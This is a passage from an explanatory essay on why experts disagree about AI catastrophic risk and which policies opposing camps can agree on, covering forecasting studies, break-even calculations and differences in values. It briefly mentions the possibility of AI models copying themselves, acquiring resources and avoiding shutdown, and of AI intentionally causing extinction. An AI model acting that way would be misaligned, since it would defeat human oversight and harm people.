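The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

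The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the study's estimate, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

The figures for one pair of participants show why. The worried participant put the risk at 22.9%, and would raise that to 30.5% if the answer was yes or lower it to 19.4% if it was no. The sceptic would stay at about 0.2% either way. A yes would widen the gap between them from about 23 percentage points to 30, and a no would narrow it to 19. Both thought no was more likely, so on average they expected the gap to shrink by about one point.

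Some answers would widen the disagreement between the groups. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The worried participants would change their own estimates in response, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not.

Part of the dispute over probability is about timing. Both groups thought AI had roughly a 90% chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group and the sceptics gave similar odds, 40% and 30% respectively, to a broader set of terrible outcomes happening within the next thousand years.

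The study measured people's beliefs about risk, and those who disagreed about risk might still have agreed about policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

A follow-up could ask both groups what they would do about each of the eight choices, then ask again after showing them a hypothetical result, such as a laboratory trial in which a new model helped many more beginners succeed. If both groups changed their minds about publishing weights while their estimates of catastrophe stayed the same, that would be direct evidence that the choice depends on the narrower question.

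A single probability also doesn't show how much people think they know. Lohn points out that someone who says 25% might have firm evidence for the whole estimate, with 25% certainty that a catastrophe will happen and 75% certainty that it won't. Another person might give the same figure while being 99.6% ignorant. The first person has little reason to wait before acting on the estimate, while the second has much more to gain from research and from policies that are easy to reverse.

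### Policies that opposed camps accept

Some people who disagree on nearly everything about AI's long-term future have found policies they all support. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, as earlier inventions did.

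That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written by authors from both camps. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can do ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

They still agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should check models during and after training, and that governments need more technical expertise. They wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers and no AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, though they disagreed about whether it would happen. These policies don't depend on their shared forecasts, some of which already look too cautious, including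 one that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029.

The statement takes no position on chip exports, open weights or a halt to training. The agreement therefore mostly covers measures that impose little burden, where disputes over the size and timing of AI risk shouldn't matter much. It is good evidence that people can pass a reporting law without first agreeing about superintelligence, but it provides little evidence about whether they could agree on the more burdensome choices.

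Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, have a more ambitious plan called "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on being able to regulate well later. Governments would hire experts, collect reports from companies, test models and help companies protect their weights from theft, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. Winter and Bullock argue that the spending would be justified even if there were a 95% chance it would be wasted.

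Their plan does depend on a disputed assumption, that there is a real possibility of AI as important as the industrial revolution within ten years. But somebody who puts the chance at 10% and somebody who puts it at 90% can both accept the plan. *AI preparedness*, by the think tank CFG, takes a similar approach for Europe and picks twenty policies that perform well in all five of its scenarios for AI.

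One objection is that a regulator may misuse its added power and staff. Winter and Bullock would address this through oversight by elected officials. Time is a more serious problem. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the shortest forecasts are right, much of this preparation may come too late. A policy that takes five years to build works well in many futures, but not if AI outperforms experts in 2029.

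Keeping options open also can't settle the choice about open weights, because developers can publish them while the government is still hiring experts.

### When the possible loss is extinction

People who fear extinction have a strong reply to the table, which is that a larger possible loss lowers the break-even probability. If AI might kill everyone and prevent all future generations, even a tiny change in that risk outweighs ordinary costs and benefits. Nearly every choice about AI could change the risk by that much, so on this view the disputes over its size and timing affect all eight choices.

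The example of the invented developer shows how powerful this argument is. When the loss was 10,000 and withholding prevented only 5% of the expected loss, publishing was the better choice at both estimates of *q*, the added probability of disaster. If the loss is 10 million, the break-even value of *q* falls from 0.02 to 0.00002. Even the optimists' estimate is 25 times that, so the developer should withhold whichever experts are right, although withholding still prevents only 5% of the expected loss.

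However, this calculation makes the loss a thousand times larger without changing *q*, even though a model is much less likely to cause extinction than to help cause an epidemic. If the larger loss is also a thousand times less likely, the expected loss is the same as before and publishing is still better.

The worried participants in the 2023 study made a similar distinction. Their median estimate was 12% for AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100 and 0.5% for people using AI to cause it. A limit on training addresses the first risk much more directly than a decision about whether to publish a model that might help beginners in a laboratory.

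High stakes also magnify effects in both directions. If we use the optimists' *q* and withholding prevents 5% of the loss, publishing adds 25 in a million to the risk. Suppose publishing also helps outside safety researchers lower the risk by 30 in a million. With a loss of 10 million, publishing then scores 60, but it scores −40 if they lower the risk by only 20 in a million. Nobody can measure differences that small, so a developer could be certain that the choice mattered enormously without knowing which option was better.

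Winter and Bullock accept that the argument from extreme losses is sound in theory, but doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the risk, since research would continue in authoritarian states. They add that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Sarma and colleagues object that weighing vast harms against modest drawbacks can justify almost any precaution. They also note that a forecast of a 20% risk doesn't show whether a particular action would change that risk.

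The objection holds when an option clearly lowers the chance of extinction and is unlikely to raise it in some other way. A training limit that inspectors could enforce in every country comes close to meeting that test, as does withholding a model that is far ahead of its rivals and could greatly speed up AI research. Amazon's Ergo does not meet it, because withholding Ergo would have hardly changed the risk.

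It is unclear whether a larger or nearer AI risk would strengthen or weaken the case for chip controls. The controls might give American companies room to slow down by widening the American lead, but they might also make Beijing less willing to negotiate limits on training.

### Disagreements about values

A difference in values can reverse a choice by itself. For example, officials may disagree about how much people who don't yet exist ought to count, which no experiment can settle. In the training-limit example, the break-even probability of catastrophe was 5%. If an official thinks extinction is 100 times worse than that example assumed, because it would also prevent future generations from existing, the break-even probability falls to 0.05%. That official should then support the limit even if they accept the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

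Attitudes to risk can divide people in the same way. *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates*, a forum post based on personal impressions, suggests that many people who want to take AI risk more seriously are more risk-averse in general. A commenter also raises the moral question of whether it would be acceptable for more advanced beings to replace humanity.

The post also describes a dispute about evidence, which is easy to confuse with one about values. Some people will act on a careful chain of reasoning, while others want a demonstration first. The sceptics in the 2023 study mostly wanted a demonstration, and said that real examples of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Measurements can slowly narrow this kind of disagreement.

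*Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, separates claims about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Officials could make a similar separation by agreeing on a set of numbers for the sake of argument. If two of them accept the same figures for the effects of chip controls and still disagree about selling the chips, more research on Huawei won't settle the disagreement. They would have to argue about how much a military advantage is worth compared with Nvidia's sales, and if that failed, put it to a vote.
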